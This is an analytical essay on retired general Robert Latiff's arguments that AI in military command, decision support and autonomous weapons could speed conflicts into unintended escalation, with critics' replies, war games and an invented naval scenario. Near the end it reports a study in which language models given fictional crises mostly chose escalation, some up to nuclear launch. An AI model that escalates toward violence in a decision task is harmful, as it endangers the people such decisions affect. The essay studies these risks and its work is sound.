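# Robert Latiff on AI, the speed of war and unintended escalation

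## Who Robert Latiff is and what he warned of in Future War (to 2017)

Robert Latiff is a retired US Air Force major general who writes and teaches about the ethics of new weapons. He argues that armed forces are building artificial intelligence (AI) into their sensors, weapons and command systems faster than anyone can understand the results, and that leaders who depend on those systems may have too little time to think in a crisis. Major powers could then slide into a war that none of them chose. Latiff made this risk central only in his second book, *Future Peace* (2022). In *Future War* (2017), he worried mostly that American leaders would make bad choices to go to war because neither they nor the public understood the weapons involved.

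### From a nuclear depot to a classroom

Latiff finished a doctorate in materials science at Notre Dame in 1974, entered the Army that year and went on to its Nuclear Weapons School. Between 1976 and 1978, he commanded the 99th Ordnance Detachment in West Germany, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Major General Robert H. Latiff*. His depot held many hundreds of tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for a battlefield, for NATO allies to use if the Soviet Union invaded western Europe. He was to release them on an authenticated order from the commander in chief. In *Book excerpt: Urges to violence*, Latiff (2022) remembers being proud of the responsibility, but also feeling "a slight shiver of dread" whenever a coded message came in.

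He moved to the Air Force in 1980. By 1986 he was in the small Pentagon office of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Latiff recalls that he and his fellow officers spent days there working on a few words for the State of the Union speech, in which Reagan would announce a hypersonic passenger airplane that might also be used as a weapon. Its backers advertised that it could be built in three years, but Ben Rich, a celebrated Lockheed engineer, doubted that anyone could build it in fifty. Latiff now tells the story as an example of how the people in charge of weapons technology, apparently including himself, are seduced by it.

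From 1999 to 2000 Latiff commanded the Cheyenne Mountain Operations Center in Colorado, which warned of missile attack on North America. From 2002 he worked at the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs US spy satellites. He headed advanced research there and then systems engineering. He retired in 2006 and later became chief technology officer of a space and intelligence business at the defense contractor SAIC, according to *Robert Latiff*, a profile by a firm that he advises.

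By then he was uneasy about some military research. He told Tobin Harshaw of Bloomberg View in December 2017, in an interview titled *Nobody's Ready for the Killer Robot*, that his doubts went back to the invasion of Iraq and to Abu Ghraib, the prison where American soldiers abused detainees. He said he had never heard anyone ask, either while he was in uniform or while he was a contractor, whether the country should be doing some of its research. He gave examples from outside AI: synthetic biology, whose ultimate effects nobody knows, and research on how electromagnetic energy affects people.

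So, by his account in the Notre Dame Graduate School's *Researching ethical warfare technology*, Latiff called the university's Reilly Center, which studies science, technology and values, told the staff what bothered him, and ended up helping to build a course. "The Ethics of Emerging Weapons Technologies" dates from 2010. According to the Reilly Center (2014), students read philosophy, history and policy alongside material on drones, cyberwarfare, robotics, data mining and the enhancement of soldiers. Many had had no contact with the military. Latiff told Harshaw that students often reacted to the new weapons at first by saying the country had to have them, but reconsidered once he asked about the ethics.

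Some of the material in *Future War* had appeared earlier. In the Wall Street Journal article *With Drone Warfare, America Approaches the Robo-Rubicon* (2013), Latiff and McCloskey argued that shrinking budgets, as much as any military theory, would push the Pentagon toward robots because soldiers cost so much. They wanted officers, politicians and the public to debate the change before it happened.

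### The terms of the argument

*Command and control* means the people, procedures, computers and communications through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders. Latiff was part of such a system at his depot, for example, where weapons could leave the store only after a coded message arrived from headquarters and an officer checked that it was genuine.

*Early warning* is the part of the system that looks for missile launches. It consists of satellites and radars, and the people and software that interpret their data. At Cheyenne Mountain, Latiff's crews had to judge whether a detected launch was a test, a satellite launch or the start of an attack, and pass the warning on to military commanders.

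Generals and scholars use *escalation* for a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a threshold that one side considers significant. In the opening scene of *Future War*, which its publisher, Knopf Doubleday, reprints in *WHO: Robert H. Latiff*, a conflict crosses several such thresholds in an afternoon. After weeks of tension with Russia over Ukraine and Syria, and sharp words with China, malware makes the turbines of several East Coast power plants spin until they tear themselves apart. A private aircraft full of explosives flies into a fueled rocket at Cape Canaveral that was about to launch a national security satellite. Commandos whom nobody can identify as any country's army attack American and allied interests on the other side of the world. The conflict has moved from argument to sabotage to armed attack, and Washington has to respond without being sure whom it is fighting.

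AI has two different roles here. A *decision-support system* is software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. In *How will technology change war?* (Wood and Schwab, 2017), an interview with the public radio program Marketplace, Latiff described the most common use. US intelligence agencies receive thousands upon thousands of streams of data every day, far more than people could look at, and software searches them for patterns. The definition includes the word "formally" because, although an analyst still decides what a pattern means, the analyst sees only what the software picked out.

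An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Wall Street Journal (2018) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area searching for enemy radars and detonates when it finds one, without human approval. Five countries had bought it by then. The newspaper contrasts it with the automatic guns and missiles that protect ships and bases against incoming rockets, where a human supervisor watches and can intervene. The less time there is, the less a supervisor can do. Paul Scharre, a specialist on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that combat might one day become too fast for people to respond, and that it is unclear how anyone would control escalation then.

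### What Latiff argued in 2017

Latiff wrote *Future War* in 2015 and 2016 (Latiff 2022, in *Technology as a Challenge to Peace*), and it grew out of the course. The book is under 200 pages, and much of it catalogs technologies such as drones that would decide in milliseconds whether to kill, robots that give orders to soldiers, and pills that erase the memory of combat. Latiff's stated concern was that people are "seemingly with reckless abandon, rushing to incorporate" computers, robots and AI into one activity after another (quoted by Knopf Doubleday). He saw technology as addictive and liable to fail.

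Latiff describes several steps by which hasty weapons purchases could lead to a bad war. Long-range and autonomous weapons take people off the battlefield, which makes killing impersonal. In a review of *Future War*, Air Force Captain Sean Thompson reports Latiff's fear that soldiers who no longer risk death may act less ethically, and that their leaders may become more willing to fight. Voters are also detached from war because the United States has an all-volunteer force and few families have anyone in it. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, this detachment makes it easy for politicians to offer military answers to foreign problems. Latiff's final concern is that politicians do not understand the weapons. The military ethicist George Lucas, who discusses Latiff's two books together in *From Future War to Future Peace* (2022), quotes the passage where Latiff connects these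 points. It warns that the country is at an "inflection point" and that, if ill-informed politicians are the only people deciding, it may find itself in wars that it should have stayed out of and cannot win.

Latiff's claim about leaders has historical support. He points to the 2011 intervention in Libya, which he thinks the country entered with too little analysis of what would follow, and to the dishonesty that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But these examples are weak evidence about technology. Neither decision depended on a weapon that the president failed to understand, and a Congress with far more technical knowledge might have voted the same way. Leaders also chose both wars deliberately, so neither resembles a war that begins because a system misread a signal.

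The claim about distance also has a known difficulty. Molly Wood, the Marketplace interviewer, reminded Latiff that drone pilots often suffer badly from post-traumatic stress, although they sit far from the people they kill. Wood and Schwab report that he agreed at once but held to his point that the enemy becomes "nothing more than an icon on a screen". A pilot who is haunted afterward may still have found it easier to fire. The pilots' suffering does undercut any simple rule that distance removes feeling. It also leaves open the part of the claim that matters most for the start of wars, which concerns presidents and ministers who were never on the battlefield.

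Kirkus Reviews thought the attention to moral questions raised *Future War* above the usual technical survey. Thompson called the first chapter a wonderful primer and was surprised to find an informed discussion of just war theory, the old body of thought on when and how one may fight. He thought the last two chapters, which complain about politicians, the media and American anti-intellectualism, "border on diatribe".

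Walker Mills, a Marine Corps officer, wrote the most searching review, *#Reviewing Future War* (2019), for The Strategy Bridge. He found the opening chapters rushed and the policy proposals weak. Latiff wants a new reserve force, more science education and mandatory national service, but does not explain how to pay for them. Mills also disputed Latiff's statement that advanced countries are losing their monopoly on the tools of war. He thought their lead was growing in the most advanced weapons, such as fighter aircraft, and accepted the claim only for things like hobby-store drones, homemade bombs and small arms. That narrower claim has held up well. By 2022 Latiff could cite nonstate fighters with armed drones in Ukraine and an attack on a Saudi oil refinery.

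Mills seems mistaken in his complaint that Latiff failed to cover hypersonic weapons, because Thompson lists long-range hypersonic vehicles among the weapons whose ethics the book surveys. As evidence for Latiff's view, Mills cited the 2018 Senate hearings, where one senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money if its users did not pay. The question is embarrassing, but it is evidence about senators and social media. It doesn't show whether the members who oversee the Pentagon understand a missile-warning network, which is probably harder to check.

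### The third offset

Developing the weapons in Latiff's catalog was also official US policy. In Pentagon language, an offset is a technology that makes up for an enemy's advantage, usually in numbers. The first offset was nuclear weapons, which countered the larger Soviet armies. The second was precision-guided weapons and the sensor networks that direct them. Each gave the United States a lead that lasted for decades. By the 2010s Russia and China had their own guided missiles and networks, and Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense under President Obama, proposed a third offset to regain the lead. According to the definition in *Future War*, quoted by Lucas, it would rest on information technology, autonomous systems, robotics, cyber techniques, nonlethal weapons and high-speed weapons.

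Killer robots were a smaller part of the plan than the headlines suggested. According to The Economist's *War at hyperspeed*, Work was mainly interested in people and machines collaborating so that people would make better decisions much faster, and in "combat teaming" of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Autonomous systems would take over where humans could not respond quickly enough.

Latiff did not reject any of this outright. He told Harshaw that Work was right about the rivals, and mentioned the cruise missiles that Russia had recently shown off in Syria. But he expected the new lead to be much shorter than the last one, which is hard to reconcile with his plea for slow and deliberate development. If an advantage lasts only a few years, every side has a reason to field its systems early and test them later, because the advantage may be gone by the time a country is certain its systems work.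 Thompson finds a moral answer in *Future War*, that the United States should keep its standards even where its adversaries do not, and hope to persuade them by example. Latiff offers no evidence that Russia or China would follow.

Latiff was also inconsistent about which country was ahead. He told Harshaw that the United States still had an advantage in autonomy and cyber. Wood and Schwab report that in the same month he told Marketplace that China would probably overtake the United States in AI, if it had not already. The two remarks do not directly contradict each other, because autonomy and AI are not quite the same thing, but they do not give a firm estimate of who was ahead.

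### Why AI and autonomy troubled him most

Harshaw asked Latiff which new technologies raise the biggest questions in the just war tradition. Latiff picked AI and autonomy, largely because "humans are not involved". He said Thomas Aquinas and Augustine asked whether the person who kills has the right intention and the authority to do so, and whether he is protecting the innocent and avoiding needless suffering. A machine has no intentions to examine, so we can only ask whether it reliably does what it should. Latiff did not believe that anybody in the business could demonstrate that.

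Latiff meant that a commander who relies on such a system trusts it without proof of how it will behave. He was not predicting that the machines would rebel, or even that they would usually fail. He named no system and cited no test in the interview, so the claim rests there on his judgment as an experienced weapons developer. It is also more convincing for some machines than for others. The Harpy looks for radar emissions, and engineers can at least try it against a range of radars. The intelligence software that Latiff described to Wood and Schwab is harder to test, because sometimes nobody has specified in advance what it should look for, and testers then have no known right answer to check its output against.

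When Harshaw turned from ethics to military advantage and asked where the Pentagon should concentrate, Latiff said he worried most about electronic warfare, including jamming and pulses that disrupt or destroy electronics. He also worried about attacks on satellites, on which the United States depends heavily. Both threats matter for AI because a decision-support system gets its information only through sensors and data links. An enemy who can blind or deceive those can influence the commander's judgment without touching the software.

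Even undisturbed sensors have limits. They can show where enemy soldiers are, how many there are and what weapons they carry, Latiff said in the interview with Wood and Schwab, but not the soldiers' state of mind. A soldier on the ground can sometimes tell whether the other side is about to attack or give up, and can press on or hold back accordingly. Latiff was talking about a battlefield, but governments face the same problem when satellite photographs show tanks near a border but not why they are there.

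## How speed could start a war nobody wants: the argument of Future Peace (2018–2022)

When Latiff wrote *Future Peace*, between 2018 and 2020, he was less interested in individual weapons than in the networks that connect them. He recalls concentrating on AI in command and control and in decision support. His moral question also shifted from how to fight justly, which *Future War* was mainly about, to when a country is right to go to war at all. The University of Notre Dame Press published the book on March 1, 2022. The press's *The Fight for More Ethical Technology in "Future Peace"* cited more than six hundred Pentagon projects that aimed to bring AI into warfighting.

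Gregory Reichberg of the Peace Research Institute Oslo distinguishes two accounts of how technology leads to war in Latiff's argument (Reichberg (2022), in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence*). In the first, leaders choose war because autonomous weapons keep their own troops out of danger. The chapter "Urges to Violence" deals with temptations of this kind. In the second, leaders stumble into war because they rely on technology that nobody has properly understood or tested, and it misleads them. This is *unintended escalation*, which no leader chooses and which results from error, misreading or automatic reaction. Patrick Bratton of the US Army War College reads Latiff as saying that this second path is the real danger (Bratton (2022), in *Accidental Escalation and Future of War and Peace*).

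### The "giant armed nervous system"

In the notes to *Future Peace* (2022), Latiff credits the title of his first chapter to the headline of a Defense One article, *The Future the US Military is Constructing* (2017). The article describes a plan on which the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines were converging, in which every jet, ship, tank and pocket device would share data with every other. General David Goldfein, then head of the Air Force, compared the plan to the way Tesla's self-driving cars avoid a pothole after a Tesla ahead of them hits it. Admiral John Richardson, head of the Navy, wanted to "network everything to everything". The services had already tried a small part of this when a Marine pilot in an F-35B sent targeting data over an experimental link to a Navy destroyer, which used the data to shoot down a practice drone.

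Goldfein's pothole also illustrates Latiff's worry. If the first car is wrong about the hole, all the cars behind it swerve for nothing. In an excerpt from the book that the technology site Engadget published in *Hitting the Books*, Latiff warns that a mistake by one networked autonomous system could spread quickly to all the others. His notes also cite several articles about octopuses, including one on how their arms make decisions without the brain. The comparison suits a force whose outlying parts might act before headquarters knows why.

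Software has to sort the data from such a network and suggest what to do. *New book addresses dangers of technological warfare* (Notre Dame News) quotes Latiff's complaint that human decision-making is "receding into the background". His complaint covers more than autonomous weapons. Reichberg points out that even an officer who gives every order depends on whatever the machine has supplied when there is very little time. He therefore wants arms control talks to cover decision-support systems as well as weapons that fire by themselves.

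### Too little time to think

In a passage that Bratton quotes, Latiff writes that fast decisions may crowd out diplomacy and lead directly to a military answer. He contrasts this with the conduct of Hal Moore, who commanded American soldiers in the Ia Drang campaign in Vietnam in 1965. During the fighting, Moore would occasionally step back to consider what was happening and what was not. Latiff thinks that political leaders with too much information and too little time lose this chance, which the philosopher Simone Weil called "the tiny interval that is reflection". But Moore made that interval for himself in the middle of a ferocious battle, so it seems to depend partly on habit and training as well as on the speed of events.

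Combat is also difficult for software because it is "highly unstructured and unpredictable". *Cheap War and What It Will Do* (Jenkins, 2022) lists some of the judgments this makes hard: whether an act was hostile, what caused it, and whether a response would be proportionate. AI has improved enormously since Latiff finished the book. A current system may be very good at recognizing a warship and following its course, but sensors still do not show what the captain intends, a limit Latiff pointed out in 2017.

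Latiff concludes that hostility, worldwide connection and automated decisions together produce "a sort of unstable equilibrium". A pencil balanced on its point is in this state, since it can stand still but the slightest push makes it fall. Relations between two armed powers may likewise look calm until an unexpected event causes a failure and then a war. Lucas disputes much of what Latiff says about technology and war but accepts this warning.

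The Engadget excerpt gives several examples of what could set off such a war. One country's hackers might only be looking around in another's electric grid, but the victim could mistake the intrusion for an attack. A program meant to steal data might break something by accident. A satellite that approaches another to photograph it could look like a weapon. In each case the victim has to guess the motive quickly. Latiff adds that American weapons are easy targets for intruders. He cites a 2018 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Testers in that study took control of weapon systems and largely escaped detection.

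Latiff's historical example is 1914, when railroads, telegraphs and mass mobilization allowed governments to deploy huge armies quickly and put them under pressure to strike before the enemy was ready. The example shows how technology can create a deadline, but it is less useful for understanding machine speed, since the crisis lasted about five weeks and ministers had time to exchange telegrams, ultimatums and proposals for mediation. If anything, it suggests that leaders can stumble into war even at that slower pace, and that a few extra hours for reflection would not always prevent it.

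Latiff's picture of future battle also contains a tension. Bratton describes one school of thought that expects commanders to be overwhelmed by information, and another that expects jamming and cyberattacks to leave them without information and unable to reach their own troops. Latiff leans toward the second. But an enemy who cuts the links in a network also cuts the path along which an error would spread. Isolated units could still act rashly, which is a different danger from one mistake spreading quickly through the entire force.

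### Normal accidents

Bratton regrets that Latiff did not use the theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in *Normal Accidents*, which would have strengthened his case. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied it to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Perrow identified two properties of dangerous systems. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not anticipate and that operators cannot recognize. *Tight coupling* means that parts react to one another so fast that an error spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, so there is usually time to correct a mistake in the timetable. In a system with both properties, strange failures are bound to occur, and people will find it very hard to keep them from growing into major accidents.

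Connecting every sensor to every weapon adds complexity, and automating the response tightens the coupling. These two problems call for different remedies. Engineers will never find all the odd interactions in a huge network by testing it, but a commander can loosen the coupling by requiring a delay before anyone or anything responds. Jenkins makes much the same point, without the theory, when he asks for more "friction" in military decisions.

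Sagan drew his evidence from declassified documents about accidents during Cold War crises, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Some of those accidents could have led to nuclear escalation, but none did. That may be because the superpowers were lucky or because their precautions worked. The record shows that accidents happen even when people try extremely hard to prevent them, but it does not give a probability of war.

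Perrow's theory also needs an addition to fit Latiff's case, because war involves an enemy who reacts. Engineers can test their own side's network, but in a crisis that network becomes part of a larger system that includes the enemy's network, and nobody has ever tested the two together.

Finance offers a real case of automated rivals reacting to one another. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9% within five minutes, and about $1 trillion of market value disappeared, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. The fall began with a large sale of futures contracts. Trading programs then bought and sold rapidly among themselves, which drove prices down further, and human investors made the fall worse by selling in alarm. A "flash war" would be the military version. Stock exchanges responded to the crash by introducing automatic pauses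 for individual stocks when prices move too quickly. These pauses work because an exchange can stop everyone's trading at once, but nobody has that authority over two armies. Another difference may make runaway escalation less likely in war, because armed forces usually restrict who may open fire, while trading programs aren't expected to need approval for each sale.

### An invented example

Suppose two navies, Blue and Red, face each other across 60 kilometers of water during a dispute. A sensor on a Blue drone mistakes a reflection off the sea for a missile leaving a Red ship. A real missile flying at 300 meters a second would take 200 seconds to arrive.

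| Time after the false reading | With human pauses | Without human pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Blue's software reports a probable attack and proposes jamming Red's radars | Blue's software reports a probable attack and starts jamming |
| 5 seconds | A Blue officer asks a nearby ship to check | Red's software treats the jamming as the start of a raid and turns on the targeting radars of its shore batteries |
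| 12 seconds | The ship's crew begins a radar search | Blue's software detects the targeting radars and fires at the batteries |
| 15 seconds | The officer waits | Red's software detects the launch and fires at Blue's ships |
| 90 seconds | The ship reports an empty sky, and the officer cancels the alert | Missiles from both sides have been in the air for more than a minute |
| 3 minutes 35 seconds | Red has noticed nothing | Missiles have hit both sides |
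| 10 minutes | The officer reports a faulty sensor | Each government learns, correctly, that the other has fired on it |

In the fast version, only the first reading is false. The targeting radars really are on and the missiles are real, so anyone who checked Blue's sensors after 12 seconds would find them working correctly. Better sensors would help only before the first response, because after that each side is giving the other real evidence of hostility.

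The officer has time to pause here because the pause takes 90 of the 200 seconds, leaving 110 to shoot down the missile if it is real. Against a hypersonic missile flying at 1,700 meters a second, about five times the speed of sound, the officer would have only 35 seconds in total and would have to decide before the second ship answered. Fast weapons can therefore remove the pause even where no AI is involved, which is why Latiff worries about hypersonic missiles as well as software.

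*Meaningful human control* is control by a person who has the time, information and authority to reject what the machine proposes. The officer in the slow version has all three. If the same officer had only ten seconds and no second radar, the approval would be a formality. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper makes this point about commanders who see a warning of invasion and have only minutes to respond. They might accept one of the options on the screen, and human involvement would then delay the escalation without preventing it.

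The example also assumes that people have programmed each side's software to answer every move with a stronger one, so speed alone is not enough to cause the escalation. If Red's designers had programmed its software to wait until something hit a Red ship or battery, the sequence would have stopped after five seconds, with some jammed radars and a protest.

To illustrate the usual view of escalation as a conscious choice, Bratton quotes a maxim from a 2008 study by RAND, a US research institute: weapons do not escalate, "people escalate with weapons". He then sets out Latiff's warning that automation could take this choice away from leaders. In the fast version, people made the relevant decisions months earlier, when they wrote the software and chose its settings, without knowing anything about this drone or this patch of sea. The maxim is right about who is responsible, but it doesn't help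 in finding someone who can stop the exchange at second 12, which is the problem Latiff describes.

### What war games add

RAND later tested a version of the idea in a war game whose players had AI and autonomous systems. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reports that the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. To show resolve, the players also changed how much autonomy their machines had, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. This complicates Latiff's account, because leaders might remove the human pause deliberately, as a threat, and then lose control of what follows. The researchers also thought that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's signals that it wants to de-escalate.

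The study was exploratory, and its insights about speed come from a single game. One game can show that a sequence of events is possible and how people might get there, but not how often it would happen. The researchers recommended playing more scenarios. One of them cautioned in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that the effect of AI on the battlefield was still unclear and that exaggerated forecasts had too much influence on the debate.

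A more recent game comes closer to Latiff's concern. In the fall of 2025, the journalist Joshua Keating took part in a simulation that Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in Washington. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes how a group of staffers and China specialists from both parties played senior Chinese commanders in a crisis over Taiwan set in May 2026. An AI-enabled defensive system helped push the crisis out of control, until the players were on the brink of all-out war. As in *Future Peace*, people remained in charge throughout, and the machine was one part of their defenses.

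But the organizers had decided in advance that the AI would cause trouble, so the game offers some evidence of how people might behave afterward and little evidence of how likely such a system is to fail. Americans playing Chinese generals may also guess wrong about what real ones would do. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, defends such games on the ground that there are no nuclear wars between states to study. When a game has been played only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why the players reached their decisions.

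In other experiments, AI made the leader's decisions. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's war-gaming program, gave five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat) fictional crises that resembled Russia's invasion of Ukraine or a Chinese threat to Taiwan. Hirsh (2025) reports in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that almost all of them preferred to escalate, in some cases as far as launching nuclear weapons. All five models are now badly out of date, so the result is poor evidence about AI in late 2026.

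It also addresses a question that was not Latiff's main concern. The leaders he describes are people who receive bad information and have no time to examine it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues similarly that governments are unlikely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, but that miscalculation, machine speed and arms racing could still make people more likely to go to war.

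### Whether AI takes time away or gives it back

Latiff mostly treats automation as reducing the time leaders have, but it could also give them more. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that AI can recognize patterns faster than people, so using it in early warning could leave leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. The article also describes the concern that, when AI selects targets from huge amounts of data, people may not have enough time to assess its recommendations.

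These claims are compatible. Suppose a government must respond to a possible attack within 20 minutes and needs 8 of them to work out what its sensors have detected. Its leader then has 12 minutes to think. If AI cuts the analysis to 2 minutes, the leader has 18. But if the rival also uses AI to prepare and launch an attack faster, and the deadline falls to 10 minutes, the leader has only 8, fewer than without AI. Each side's AI can therefore give its own leader more time while leaving the other side's leader less. Latiff's argument holds only if AI shortens the deadline by more than it shortens the analysis. That is plausible for hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks, but much less so for an army that must spend weeks moving tanks to a border.

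*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a paper in the Texas National Security Review, gives arguments on both sides. Armed forces want AI partly so that they can act faster than an opponent can decide. Under that pressure, people tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgment, and they may trust a new system more than it deserves. On the other hand, leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis, and the difficulty of validating AI has hindered the American military in adopting it. The author thinks there is too little evidence to settle the question empirically, particularly for nuclear forces.

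An accident involving machines may even be easier to forgive. Reichberg cites Nathan Leys, who argues that a government could blame a malfunction and back away without losing face, and that "destroyed [autonomous weapon systems] do not have grieving families." The excuse works only if the other side believes it and only while the losses are machines. In the invented example, Blue could plausibly apologize for the jamming, but by the fourth minute missiles have hit its crewed ships.

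## What four critics said and how Latiff answered (2022–2024)

Four scholars discussed *Future Peace* with Latiff at an "Author Meets Critics" session, and the philosophy journal *Existenz* printed their essays with his reply. The issue is dated Spring 2022, but the essays came out in February 2024, so they also deal with the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Latiff conceded several points, including one that many readers would have taken for a main claim of the book.

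### Whether new weapons cause wars

George Lucas of the US Naval Academy asked which wars had happened because somebody built a new weapon, and could think of none. He argues that governments fight over political and economic disputes when they cannot reach a settlement or lose patience with trying. Technology affects how destructive a war is, how many civilians die and who wins. He thinks writers on military technology often mistake these effects for an effect on how often wars occur.

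Lucas cites the hydrogen bomb as a weapon that probably prevented a war, although he adds that the superpowers' rivalry then moved into proxy wars and insurgencies. The United States also built smaller nuclear weapons for a war in Europe, like those Latiff once guarded, but never used them. From the 1970s, frustration with weapons too destructive to use led designers toward small, accurate ones. Precision-guided bombs helped end the Gulf War of 1991, which had begun for ordinary political reasons, and Lucas thinks they made later wars less deadly for both soldiers and civilians.

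Latiff replied that he "could not agree more" about the political origins of war. He was not sure he had ever said that technology causes more wars, and if he had, he had sent the wrong message. But he wrote that he does think leaders are more willing to go to war when they have "an unquestioning belief" in what new weapons can do.

The critics had good reason to read him the other way. Jenkins quotes a line from *Future Peace* that new technologies "make war easier and are making matters worse", and Reichberg found the claim at several points in the book. Latiff has not entirely abandoned it, because in the same reply he tells Jenkins that he still thinks conflict becomes more likely as it becomes cheaper. If new weapons make war cheaper, that view implies the claim he had just withdrawn.

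For the narrower claim, Latiff cites Vladimir Putin, who boasted before the invasion of Ukraine about missiles that would make Russia unstoppable, and who had said that the leader in AI would rule the world. Latiff suggests that if Putin believed this, it may have influenced his decision to invade. The example is weak because Putin made the remark about AI in September 2017, more than four years before the invasion, and a leader can advertise missiles to frighten others without trusting them himself. Someone who expected the Ukrainian government to collapse within days also would not have needed much faith in new weapons.

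The other critics' essays contain better support for Latiff's claim. Bratton quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who found that governments deciding on war commonly underestimate the losses it will bring. Faith in a new weapon could be one cause of this mistake. Reichberg cites Stephanie Carvin, who attributes America's readiness to fight far from home to hubris after its 1991 victory in the Gulf War. Latiff could have used this point to answer Lucas. Precision bombs did not cause the Gulf War, but their success in it may have made later wars look easy. Bratton doubts that American officers think this way, since in twenty years of teaching them he has rarely heard one predict an easy war. But Latiff's claim is mainly about the politicians who give officers their orders.

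Latiff handled the nuclear counterexample less well. He called nuclear weapons a special case that nobody should compare with other technologies. This is inconsistent with his argument earlier in the same essay, where he uses the atomic bomb as evidence that leaders who invest in superweapons intend to use them. His example is Robert Oppenheimer's remark that the decision to use the bomb "was implicit in the project."

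On precision weapons, Latiff answered that accuracy has not obviously prevented any war, and that armed forces may use accurate weapons so much more often that the benefit disappears. He cites a forecast that the market will grow almost 6% a year from 2022 to 2030. If a guided bomb kills a fifth as many bystanders as an unguided one, an air force would have to drop five times as many bombs to cancel the gain. The forecast growth totals less than 60% over the whole period, and it measures sales rather than bombs dropped. Latiff leaves open whether greater use cancels the benefit.

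Lucas still accepts the most important warning in *Future Peace*. He calls the instability that AI and cyber technology produce a "clear and present danger" because it increases the risk of accidents and political misperceptions. He cannot name a war that began this way, so the warning would fail the test he applied to Latiff's other claims. He relies instead on the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War, when survival depended on the common sense of a few individuals. This seems reasonable, because an example would come too late to be useful, and an accidental war between major powers could be worth a lot of effort to prevent even if it were very unlikely in any given year.

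### Tested software, and malfunction as an excuse

Reichberg objected that Latiff condemned all military AI without distinguishing between types. He contrasted Aegis, the system that US warships use to track and shoot down incoming missiles, with newer systems that learn from large amounts of data. Aegis works mainly from rules and knowledge that people wrote into it. Engineers understand this method well, and the Navy has tested Aegis and refined its crews' training over many years. Even the designers of the newer systems may be unable to trace how a system reached a result. Reichberg thought most of Latiff's fears applied only to these newer systems.

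Latiff called this "a valid comment". He agreed that systems built on professional expertise and orderly data are less worrying than those trained on data that may be biased, sparse or arbitrary. He also thought AI was safer in predictable work such as logistics, where an enemy has less chance to deceive it.

He may have conceded too much. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, believed it was descending toward them. Even if years of testing show that software reports the right altitude, frightened people may still misread it in the few minutes they have. That risk was a large part of Latiff's worry about decision support.

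Reichberg also drew a challenge from Leys, who argued that leaders could blame a malfunction and back away from a crisis. Leys wrote in 2018 that the United States would have no legal duty or moral reason to answer a drone's intrusion into an ally's territory with force, because the intrusion might be accidental. He also doubted that autonomy makes leaders much more tempted to strike, because stealth bombers and remotely piloted drones already let the United States retaliate at little risk to its own people. Reichberg noted that Leys also considers the opposing arguments, and wanted more research before anyone drew a conclusion.

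Latiff's reply does not address Leys, but his argument about speed suggests how he might have answered. A government needs time to discover a malfunction, explain it and be believed, so blaming a malfunction helps in a crisis that lasts days but not in an exchange that lasts minutes. Once governments accept that drones sometimes attack by mistake, an aggressor can also describe a deliberate attack as a mistake, and honest explanations become harder to believe. Leys's point about existing bombers and drones is harder to answer. It means that Latiff's fear of risk-free war applies to remote weapons in general, and that making them autonomous may add little to it.

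Reichberg added an argument that Latiff had not made explicitly. One country may attack another because it fears that the other will soon be too strong to resist, which international relations scholars discuss as part of the "security dilemma". AI could increase this fear if governments think that acting at machine speed gives a decisive advantage. Even without a war, the same fear could lead them to field weapons before testing them properly. The head of a Norwegian defense company told Reichberg that testing an advanced military system can take more than eight years.

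### Cheap war and rivals who show no restraint

Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, mostly agreed with Latiff and tried to explain his view in economic terms. When something becomes cheaper, people want more of it. American wars have become more expensive in dollars and now cost trillions, but the government borrows the money and voters hardly notice. About 1% of society serves in the volunteer force and bears the physical danger. Politicians therefore risk little when they threaten or start a war.

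Jenkins proposes to increase the personal risk of supporting a war. Everyone of military age would vote on whether to go to war, and if a majority voted yes, only those who voted yes would be liable for the draft. Representative Louis Ludlow proposed a constitutional amendment requiring such a vote several times between 1935 and 1940, with an exception for an attack on the United States. His proposal did not link the vote to the draft. Jenkins admits that his own version has a flaw, because someone who thinks a war is just might vote no to avoid fighting in it.

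Latiff thought the scheme no more workable or fair than an ordinary draft. He wants everyone to serve, without exceptions, so that the public has to think about war and peace. He concedes that the United States is very unlikely to introduce any form of conscription unless somebody attacks it, so his own version remains a subject for public discussion.

Neither plan would do much about unintended escalation. A referendum can restrain a president who wants a war, but there is no time to hold one while a missile is in the air. Jenkins's other suggestion, that policymakers find responsible ways to put "friction" into military decisions, is much better suited to that danger, but a country that pauses before firing loses time it may need if the attack is real. Pausing is much less risky if the enemy pauses too. Latiff did not respond to this suggestion.

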